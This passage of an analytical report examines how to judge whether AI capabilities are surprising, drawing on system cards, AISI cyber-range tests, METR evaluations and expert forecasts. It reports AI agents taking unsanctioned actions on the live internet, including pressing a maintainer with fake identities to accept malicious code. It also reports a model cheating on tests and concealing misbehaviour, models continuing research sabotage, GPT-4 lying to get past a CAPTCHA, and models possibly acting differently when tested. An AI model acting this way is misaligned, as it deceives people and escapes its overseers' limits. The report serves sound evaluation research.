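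Under this standard the episode was not unexpected, because independent testers at ARC had observed it before the release. The description is also specific, naming the website and the puzzle and quoting the lie. However, OpenAI published the card only on the day it released the model, so a capability that was expected by this standard was still news to everyone outside OpenAI and ARC.

ARC's negative conclusion, that the early versions of GPT-4 could not copy themselves across the internet, was weaker than its positive one about the CAPTCHA. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which OpenAI said improved on some of the earlier versions' limitations. If the released GPT-4 had been able to copy itself, ARC's report would have been fair evidence that this was surprising, but only to someone who expected the final version to resemble the early ones. The CAPTCHA finding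 did not depend on that assumption, because later versions of a model rarely lose that kind of ability.

### Claude Opus 5 and the incidents of July 2026

AISI tested Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In "The Last Ones", an attack on a company network, the model reached the final objective in 8 of 10 attempts. "Doing Life" is similar but has some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 got to step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, two other Anthropic models. It did not complete "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

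AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them, and that the two Mythos models were similarly capable. It added that its test ranges had no active defenders and that it gave the agent (a model with tools, left to work through many steps) a starting point and an objective.

Anthropic published this on 24 July. The next day AISI began a routine evaluation of seven models on two ranges, with 122 runs in all. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems on 28 July. In 10 of the runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, and Opus 5 took none. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer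 to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The onyxdigital blog post *It was in the system card* disputes that nobody saw this coming, arguing that testers had measured, named and published "the capability that caused the harm" days before the harm occurred. It quotes the card accurately. Since AISI found no harm, the claim must be about the capability the agents used, and the two records differ on that capability in several ways.

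| | AISI's assessment, published 24 July | Most serious sequence, 25–28 July |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 5, with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview judged similar | Mythos 5 |
| Target | Small simulated networks with weak security | A real software project and its maintainers |
| Starting point | Inside the network, with the objective given | Outside, with a target that the agent picked |
| Weaknesses used | Outdated software, configuration errors, reused passwords and other credentials | People's trust |
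| Result | One range completed in 8 of 10 attempts (Opus 5) | Failure |

The assessment names Mythos 5 specifically, not just models of its type. But it covers what an attacker can do after gaining access, and deceiving a maintainer is a way to gain access. The July sequence would therefore count as unlisted under the drug-safety rule on specificity. It would count as listed only under a description as loose as "Mythos 5 can carry out cyberattacks without human help".

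onyxdigital also cites Mythos 5's skill at turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, which it did in 221 of 250 trials. That is a poor guide to whether a model can talk a stranger into accepting bad code. A closer entry is CyScenarioBench, a test by the security firm Irregular that includes simulated employees with varying awareness of security. Mythos 5 solved 47.0% of the nine challenges that Anthropic used, on average, against 33.7% for Opus 5. If any of the nine required deceiving an employee, part of the July sequence was on record after all, but Anthropic's description of the test leaves this open.

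The fit looks better for a separate set of incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which its models reached real organisations through weak passwords and other basic flaws. onyxdigital stresses that AISI's assessment appeared six days before the disclosure, but that doesn't show that it came before the breaches themselves.

### What surprised the testers

The agents' behavior surprised AISI most. It wrote that the activity occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had not foreseen that they would use it to target real people. An assessment of whether a model can attack a network does not show whether it will attack targets that nobody asked it to attack.

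The instructions were partly to blame. In its own account of the tests, OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but gave the agents no explicit rules for using the internet. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. In other runs, agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is still unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. This matters because a model that believes it is in a fictional exercise is showing a different tendency from one that knows it isn't.

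AISI had tested Opus 5 for misbehaviour as well as hacking, and the results are in the same system card. AISI gave the model the role of a research assistant and checked whether it would sabotage work on AI safety. Opus 5 never did so unprompted. In a second test, AISI gave each model a session in which the model appeared to have already begun the sabotage. Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.1%. Mythos 5 did so in 13.6%, far more often than any other model in the comparison.

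Of everything published on 24 July, this figure, rather than the result from the cyber ranges, arguably came closest to indicating what would happen over the following days. It concerned behaviour, and it singled out the model that went on to take 17 of the 19 actions. But sabotaging research is very different from deceiving a stranger on the internet, and AISI had said plainly that the figure covered no other form of misbehaviour than research sabotage.

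Another figure in the card suggested that unsanctioned actions would be rare. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get round restrictions, or to reach services illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It described the rate for Mythos 5 as comparable. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. These numbers are compatible because a completion is a single response and a run contains many, and because Anthropic's staff were not mostly asking for very hard hacking exercises with the filters off. The nine runs were also not independent, since some agents found and reused accounts and materials that earlier ones had left behind. Even so, anyone who had used the 0.01% figure to forecast the results of AISI's tests would have been badly wrong, and the card gave no figure for conditions like those.

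Some specialists were not surprised. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. He was surprised that AISI had set up its tests that way. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributed the incidents to an old problem in machine learning, in which systems find shortcuts their designers did not intend. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more struck that similar behaviour kept appearing at several companies despite their strong incentives to remove it. AISI itself had evidence of the general tendency. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* notes that the institute had recently found cheating in every frontier model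 it checked for such behaviour.

These comments all came after the event, so they are weaker evidence of what people expected than a document written beforehand. AISI's admission is more persuasive because it counts against the institute. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products, but a stunt is harder to believe of a government body reporting its own mistakes.

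A change in the developer's own assessment is even stronger evidence. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from its models (roughly, the danger that they do serious harm by acting against their makers' intentions) as very low. In the system card for its next models, Anthropic raised the rating to low and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Measuring surprise as a shift in belief requires a written record of beliefs before and after, which is rarely available but exists here. The shift was modest and concerned how the models behave.

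onyxdigital's best point survives all this. AISI had good evidence that these models could attack real systems, and it continued to give them open internet access. AISI concedes as much, writing that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

### Three estimates for one model

Sometimes an outside test is too inconclusive to set any expectation. METR gives models software tasks and compares their results with the time skilled people need for the same work. From this it estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

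When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and used prohibited methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it scored those attempts.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

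None of the three ways of handling a cheating attempt isolates the model's capability. The model might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate what it can do. Scoring it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempt avoids both mistakes, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more.

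Suppose a user had shown in August that Sol could complete 50-hour projects half the time. The result would have been unexpected under the first estimate, because 50 hours is above the whole interval. It would have been disappointing under the second, because it is far short of 270 hours, and unremarkable under the third, because it is well inside the interval. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and behind Claude Mythos.

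The method can work in other cases. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. 50-hour projects would clearly have been a surprise against that baseline.

METR concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. But it based this conclusion on the developer's evidence (other test scores that OpenAI had shared) and the field's (the long-term trend in AI capabilities), so anyone who cites it as independent confirmation of either is counting the same evidence twice.

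METR's post was more useful about Sol's behaviour than about its capabilities, because the model's cheating ruined the capability measurement. On 26 June, a month before AISI caught Sol taking two unsanctioned actions, METR recorded that the model tended to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour. It also warned that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### What a test that finds nothing can establish

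The main objection to this standard is that a test can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. In a 2024 test they cite, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

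Poor elicitation is only one way for a test to miss something. Barnett and Thiergart explain in *Declare and Justify* that trusting a reassuring result also means assuming the testers thought of every route to harm. It also means assuming that a model which fails the test task would fail the real one, which is false if the model can reach the same end by a different path. For example, an agent that failed every step of a simulated network attack on AISI's cyber ranges might still be good at deceiving a maintainer.

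This is a serious objection to treating a test as proof of safety. For judging surprise it matters less, because surprise depends on what people had reason to expect, and a test that finds nothing does change that, by an amount that depends on how good the test was. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and d the probability that the test would detect it if it were there. If the test finds nothing, and assuming that it never gives a false alarm, the probability falls to

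p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose that p is 50%, so discovering the capability would carry 1 bit of surprisal. If a thorough test with d at 90% finds nothing, the probability falls to about 9%, and a later discovery carries 3.5 bits. If a weak test with d at 30% finds nothing, the probability is still 41%, and a later discovery carries only 1.3 bits. If nobody looked for the capability, d is zero and the probability stays at 50%. This was roughly the case on 24 July for a model's ability to deceive strangers on the internet, at least in AISI's tests.

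Testers seldom know d, and the GPT-4 Turbo example suggests that they can easily overestimate it. They can make it easier to estimate by reporting which version they had, how much effort they spent and what they left out, as AISI did for Opus 5. If testers have everything that users will have and more, including a model without safeguards, d is reasonably high for anything users are likely to find soon after release. It falls as time passes and people build better tools.

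For behaviour, d is harder to determine because a model may act differently when it detects a test. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time when AISI asked it to tell records of real use from synthetic imitations of them. It rarely mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, but AISI could not rule out that models notice tests and act on this without writing it down. Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, but METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less in tests, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

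## Judging surprise against expert forecasts

Working out how far a negative test should lower the probability of a capability requires a starting probability. Forecasters supply one, which system cards and test reports do not include.

A recorded probability is more precise than ordinary language. People would call both a 40% event and a 2% event "unlikely", but the first carries 1.3 bits of surprisal and the second 5.6. The baseline also comes from the field rather than the developer, so a company cannot change the result by padding a list or leaving something out. Forecasters also build up a track record, so over enough questions anyone can check whether they are well calibrated, meaning that events they rated at 10% happened about one time in ten.

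The main reason to insist on a recorded number, though, is that people are bad at working out afterwards what they expected.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments on hindsight with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. They then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. For this campaign, the outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one.

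One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. In one run, students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. The average for a Gurkha victory also rose, from 21.3% to 38.4%, among students who believed a false report that the Gurkhas had won.

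Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, with four different events, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The odds roughly doubled, and they rose most for the outcomes that had looked least likely. In one psychiatric case, uninformed readers gave an outcome a 6.3% probability, while readers who believed it had occurred gave it 12.3%. Measured in bits, the surprise fell by a quarter, from 4.0 to 3.0.

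Fischhoff acknowledged that learning how something turned out can be a good reason to revise an estimate, so in the second experiment he told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. This last result is the most relevant to AI, because a claim that "everyone in the field saw this coming" is a guess about what other people thought before they knew.

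People's memories of their own forecasts don't help much either. In another study, Fischhoff and a colleague collected forecasts about President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked the same people to recall their answers. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

Attempts to replicate the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT, a project that catalogues repeat studies, lists three attempts under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. A 2021 study with 890 participants reproduced the second experiment, with an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, but attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. Both failures come from work that combined hindsight with depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent. A related experiment from 1977 is closer to the present subject because it asked people how predictable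 the results of scientific studies had been. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one successful repeat, with 608 participants and a smaller effect of 0.4 standard deviations. It is therefore uncertain how much hindsight distorts any particular dispute about AI, but writing the forecast down first removes the problem with almost no effort.

### A survey taken between discovery and publication

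Most surprising results concern something nobody thought to ask forecasters about. One research team still got a baseline after making its discovery, but before anyone else knew of it.

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without telling them. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious advice and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason. The team named the effect emergent misalignment.

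Before releasing the paper, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in among other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to co-author Owain Evans, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the mention of Hitler. When people on social media called the finding obvious, Evans pointed to this survey. One of them replied that he disagreed with the researchers surveyed. He may well have expected the result, but he had already seen it when he said so, and Fischhoff's students could not discount that kind of knowledge even when told to.

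Like Fischhoff's uninformed readers, the respondents didn't know which results were real, so hindsight couldn't have influenced their answers.

However, the survey is a weak measurement of surprise. Evans called it a "little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, and when he announced the result, he gave the direction of the answers but not the ratings or the number of respondents. The ratings of the decoys matter as much as those of the real results, because if respondents called nearly everything on the list surprising, the real findings did not stand out. A rating of surprise is also not a probability, so it can't be converted into bits. The later paper *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* nonetheless cites the survey as showing that the effect was "highly unexpected".

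The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, contains the wider claim that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. This is weaker evidence than a survey with ratings would be, because the lack of a prediction may just mean that nobody had considered the question.

The results the respondents rated are tendencies, so strictly the survey shows surprise at a behaviour rather than a capability. According to the supplement, though, a capability underlies the behaviour. The best current explanation is that the model infers a malicious intention behind its training examples and applies it in other situations. Smaller models barely do this. The team found almost no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o-mini, and more in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o.

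The method is not limited to behaviour. A developer that discovers an unlisted ability during testing could put it on a list with a dozen abilities that it looked for and did not find. Before publishing the system card, it could ask outside specialists to estimate the probability that the model has each one. Their estimates would show what the field expected of this model.

### The mathematics olympiad and other forecasts from 2022

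Forecasts made years ahead are rarer. The largest set of these about AI with known outcomes comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in fields such as AI and biosecurity, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Their forecasts included scores on three tests of language models and the date when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

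AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities below for the outcomes that occurred. This report adds the surprisal.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
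| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |

If "unexpected" means an event that forecasters gave a probability of 5% or less, which is at least 4.3 bits of surprise, only one entry in the table qualifies. The olympiad result was unexpected to the superforecasters, while the specialists thought it unlikely but gave it more than 5%.

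The four events were not independent. All of them depended on how quickly language models would improve in general, so one mistaken belief about that could produce all four errors. Adding up the columns, which gives 9 bits for the specialists and 15 for the superforecasters, therefore overstates how surprising the results were when taken together. The table shows that both groups expected too little from AI between 2022 and 2025, but it is much weaker evidence that they always do.

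The same people expected far more from green technology than it delivered, so they did not underrate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

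### The virology threshold

A more recent study appears to show a larger error. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about how language models might change the risk of a man-made epidemic. One milestone they asked about was a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, the SecureBio test about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, on which o3 scored 44%.

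SecureBio built the test from questions that 68 virologists drew from their own work. It had other experts review each question, and threw out those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322, of which 221 include an image. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists given questions matched to their specialities averaged 22.1%, about half of o3's score, and that o3 beat 94% of them on the questions each had answered. A plausible explanation for the virologists' low average is that the answer key records what several virologists agreed on. SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than it had expected at finding that consensus, and that models are surprisingly good at it.

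The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which experts forecast when a model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists, a harder milestone than beating a typical virologist. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models reached this milestone. Most respondents expected that to happen after 2030, but when the researchers and SecureBio then tested o3, they found that it already matched a top team as of April 2025.

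A median date doesn't determine the surprisal of an earlier arrival, even when the date is off by more than five years. It shows only that the forecaster gave less than even odds to anything earlier. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone even odds of arriving within six years, with the same chance each year if it hasn't already arrived. She gives the first year 11%, so arrival in that year carries 3.2 bits of surprisal. Another forecaster has the same median date but is convinced that models need at least several more years. He gives the first year 1%, which makes the surprisal 6.6 bits. A panel meant to serve as a baseline should therefore state a probability for each year, or at least the date by which it gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving.

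The forecast also combined two estimates, one of how good the models already were and one of how fast they would improve. The first was probably badly wrong. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before o3. The institute writes that models achieved some of the milestones in the months after the survey, so they had probably passed the typical virologist well before the respondents answered. SecureBio had not expected this either when it began testing the models.

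Working virologists had little chance to find out what language models could do. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken the test whether a model as good as they were would speed up their research. Almost all of them expected large gains, but none were using language models in their work. They were not the people in the survey, but they belonged to the same profession.

Forecasters may not know what models can already do, or they may misjudge how quickly models will improve, and only the second error is about progress. Telling forecasters the current scores corrects the first, so a survey could separate the two by giving half the respondents the latest results before asking for a date, then comparing the halves. This study did not do that, so it is strong evidence that specialists did not know what models could do, but weaker evidence that they misjudge the pace of progress.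 That pace was fast in Justen (2025), *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold.

A forecast tied to a test also needs to specify the test's version. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the Virology Capabilities Test as having 279 questions, 43 fewer than SecureBio first announced.

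### When forecasters expected too much

In the summer of 2025, when o3 was still among the leading models, a trial in Massachusetts tested whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work. The forecasters erred in the other direction for this trial.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Each participant worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The main measure was how many participants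 completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 with models managed it, or 5.2%, and five of the 76 without, or 6.6%.

Before the trial's results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the two numbers (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The people who ran the trial had also made their own assumptions when they calculated how many participants they needed.

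| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Assumption in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts fell between the virologists and the superforecasters. Active Site, which ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results surprised many experts.

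A short calculation shows where the surprise lies. If 12% had been the true success rate with the internet alone, the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people would have been about 9%, which is nothing remarkable. If 27% had been the true rate with models, the chance of four or fewer among 77 would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16% it would have been about 1 in 280. (The forecasters themselves weren't claiming such precision, since they gave ranges as well as medians.)

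The trial gives less reason to reject the experts' forecast of how much models would help. The median forecasts implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial's estimate was 0.79, but so few people succeeded in either group that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.25. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the intermediate steps. The trial is therefore good evidence that beginners found the work much harder than the experts had expected, but it does little to show that models were useless to them.

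The same model, o3, had outscored 94% of virologists on a test of troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial measured what beginners could get out of the models, which is different from capability if capability means what a model can do when competent people prompt it. Specialists could, without contradiction, underestimate what models can do for competent users and overestimate what beginners can get out of them. Whether experts over- or underestimate "AI in virology" therefore depends on which of the two is meant.

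Although the result had high surprisal, it did little to change the forecasters' beliefs about epidemics. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

That 0.3% is odd because experts in the earlier study had put the risk at 1.5% if models matched a top team of virologists. By the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, o3 had done so, yet their panel's median was the same as the earlier panel's median without that milestone. The comparison is loose because the people and the wording were different, but it suggests that experts are unreliable judges of how much a capability will alarm them once it arrives.

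### Correcting for past error

The obvious objection to this standard is that it will label ordinary progress unexpected if specialists keep underestimating AI. Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance to each of twenty capabilities, and ten of them appear within the year. Each of the ten carries 3.3 bits of surprise, but a well-calibrated panel would have seen about two appear, so the word "unexpected" describes the panel's forecasting more than the models.

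Knowing that specialists were surprised ten times is useful, because other people use their forecasts to plan. But it doesn't show which one of the ten capabilities broke with the usual pattern.

A natural remedy is to correct the forecasts using the panel's own record. If events that it rated at 10% have happened 30% of the time, a reader can treat its next 10% as 30%, and the surprisal drops from 3.3 bits to 1.7. A more general method multiplies the odds by a constant k, which the analyst estimates from questions that have already been settled:

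p′ / (1 − p′) = k · p / (1 − p)

In this formula, p is the panel's probability and p′ is the corrected one. If k is 4, for example, the superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad becomes 8.6%, which happens to match the specialists' forecast.

Finding k is the hard part. On all four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, progress exceeded what the forecasters thought likely. A value of k fitted to those four alone would be infinite and would turn every forecast of an advance into a certainty. To get a sensible value, the analyst also needs questions on which AI fell short, and needs many questions that don't all depend on the same underlying trend.

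The analyst also has to decide which past questions resemble the new one. A correction learned from test scores would have raised the forecasts for the laboratory trial, which were already several times too high. Hong and colleagues cite social science research that found that forecasters, on average, overestimate the effects of experimental treatments. So there may be at least two opposite biases, with forecasters underestimating how well models score and overestimating how much they help the people who use them. Treating the two kinds of question separately seems right, but many capabilities would be hard to classify. For example, a model's ability to persuade a stranger to accept malicious code depends on both the model and the stranger.

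Forecasters also learn from experience. After seeing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' panel predicted that only 7% of people with models would succeed if someone repeated it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If an AI panel has similarly learned from results and raised its expectations since 2022, applying the old correction to its new forecasts would correct for the same error twice. Repeated surveys of the same people would show whether the gap is closing, and the Forecasting Research Institute has announced such a panel on AI progress.

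Correction is still useful, but it changes what the forecast means. The raw forecast records what specialists expected, while the corrected forecast is what a reader who knew their record ought to have expected, and possibly nobody on the panel believed it. Both are worth reporting. A capability with high surprisal under the raw forecast and low surprisal under the corrected one is the sort of progress that this panel usually misses. A capability with high surprisal under both is a much better candidate for a real break. The analyst must fix k before the event, though, or hindsight will affect the choice of correction.

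### Who counts as an expert

The result can depend on who is on the panel. The olympiad gold carried 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the specialists, and on AI in general the specialists came closer. In the laboratory trial the order was reversed. Superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, who knew the work best, did worst. (With only 17 virologists the differences were not statistically significant, although the order of the three groups held up in more than 75% of the random resamplings that Parry and colleagues ran.)

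In AI, in green technology and in the laboratory trial, the specialists expected more than the superforecasters did. The results therefore seem to conflict on whether expertise helps, because the specialists looked well informed when the advance arrived and naive when it didn't. Across all 38 settled questions of the 2022 tournament, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Specialists may simply lean towards change in their own subject. If so, an assessment that relies on their forecasts will understate surprise, and one that relies on superforecasters will overstate it.

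A good forecast about the Virology Capabilities Test required knowledge of both virology and language models, but the study recruited its experts mainly for their knowledge of virology. People who build models would have known the technology better, but might have had little idea how hard the questions were. Expertise can even mislead forecasters. The virologists thought that 30% of beginners would succeed using the internet alone, but only 6.6% did, perhaps because routine work looks easier to experts than it is.

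Whoever sits on the panel, the baseline should be the median forecast, not one member's forecast picked out later. In the 2022 tournament, the median was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation. With 169 forecasters, somebody will nearly always have given the event a high probability. Citing that person afterwards as proof that "experts predicted it" is another form of hindsight bias, as is citing the most sceptical member as proof that nobody did.

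But even the median has a modest record. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that the tournament's medians beat a rule that assumed no change, and no evidence that they beat one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events, which favors simple rules.

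## Judging surprise against the state of the art and its trend

If we can't show that a panel predicts better than a rule that extends the current trend, it may be simpler to use the trend instead. Under this standard, a capability is expected if comparable models already had it, or if their past progress suggested it would appear by the date it did.

The standard has a lot in its favour. When two rival models can already name the author of an anonymous essay, no informed person should be surprised that a third can, even if its developer left the capability out of the system card. As with a forecast, the developer doesn't control the baseline. Developers and outside testers also publish dated scores for their own reasons, so a baseline often exists for a capability that nobody thought to ask forecasters about.

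### The closest prior art

Patent law has long used a similar comparison. An inventor cannot patent something that is obvious given the prior art, which is roughly everything publicly known before the application. An applicant can answer a charge of obviousness by showing that the invention produces "unexpected results". Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's examination manual, the applicant must compare the invention with the closest prior art, not a weaker example.

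The manual assumes that any change to a known product will change its properties somewhat, so a difference alone doesn't show that a result was unexpected. The difference must be larger than a skilled person would have expected, and both statistically and practically significant. The evidence must also be as broad as the claim. An applicant who shows a surprising result at one temperature can't normally claim a whole range of temperatures.

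These rules carry over to AI fairly well. The June model in the invented example was much better at naming authors than its developer's previous model, but it was catching up with its March rivals. The comparison is closest when both models had the same tools and budget. A surprising result at attacking one web browser doesn't establish a surprising ability at hacking in general.

Patent examiners imagine a skilled person who knows all the relevant prior art. Real specialists don't know all of it, as the virologists who had never used language models showed. A standard based on the state of the art therefore measures what an informed person should have expected, which may be more than anyone actually expected.

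Prior art also shows the field at only one point in time, and in AI it is soon out of date. A model can beat every rival on the day of its release and still perform no better than past progress would lead us to expect, so the comparison needs to include the trend as well as rival models.

### From 2 Firefox exploits to 181

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good test of the standard because people compared it with its predecessor, its rivals and several trends. The dispute is about its skill at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker could use) and writing exploits (working attacks that use those flaws).

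A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. (Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) dates the news to 6 March.) Anthropic then gave the model the flaws it had found and asked it to write an exploit that would read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits that worked, but only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines malicious web pages.

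Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was "far better" at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, but that the gap was unlikely to last very long at the current rate of progress.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, which would use it to secure important software under Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the Firefox experiment with the new model, which produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. The system card lists 250 attempts, so if both documents describe the same runs, the success rate was 72%.

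Anthropic found that almost all of those 181 successful runs relied on the same two flaws. When it removed those two, Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models. Mythos Preview used four distinct flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and did so unreliably. The test also left out the sandbox.

In its March statement, the developer anticipated the direction of the jump but gave no date or size. Even that may not have been much of a prediction, because whoever wrote the statement may already have known something about the new model. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, described their April findings as the work of the past month. They also wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have these skills, which had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

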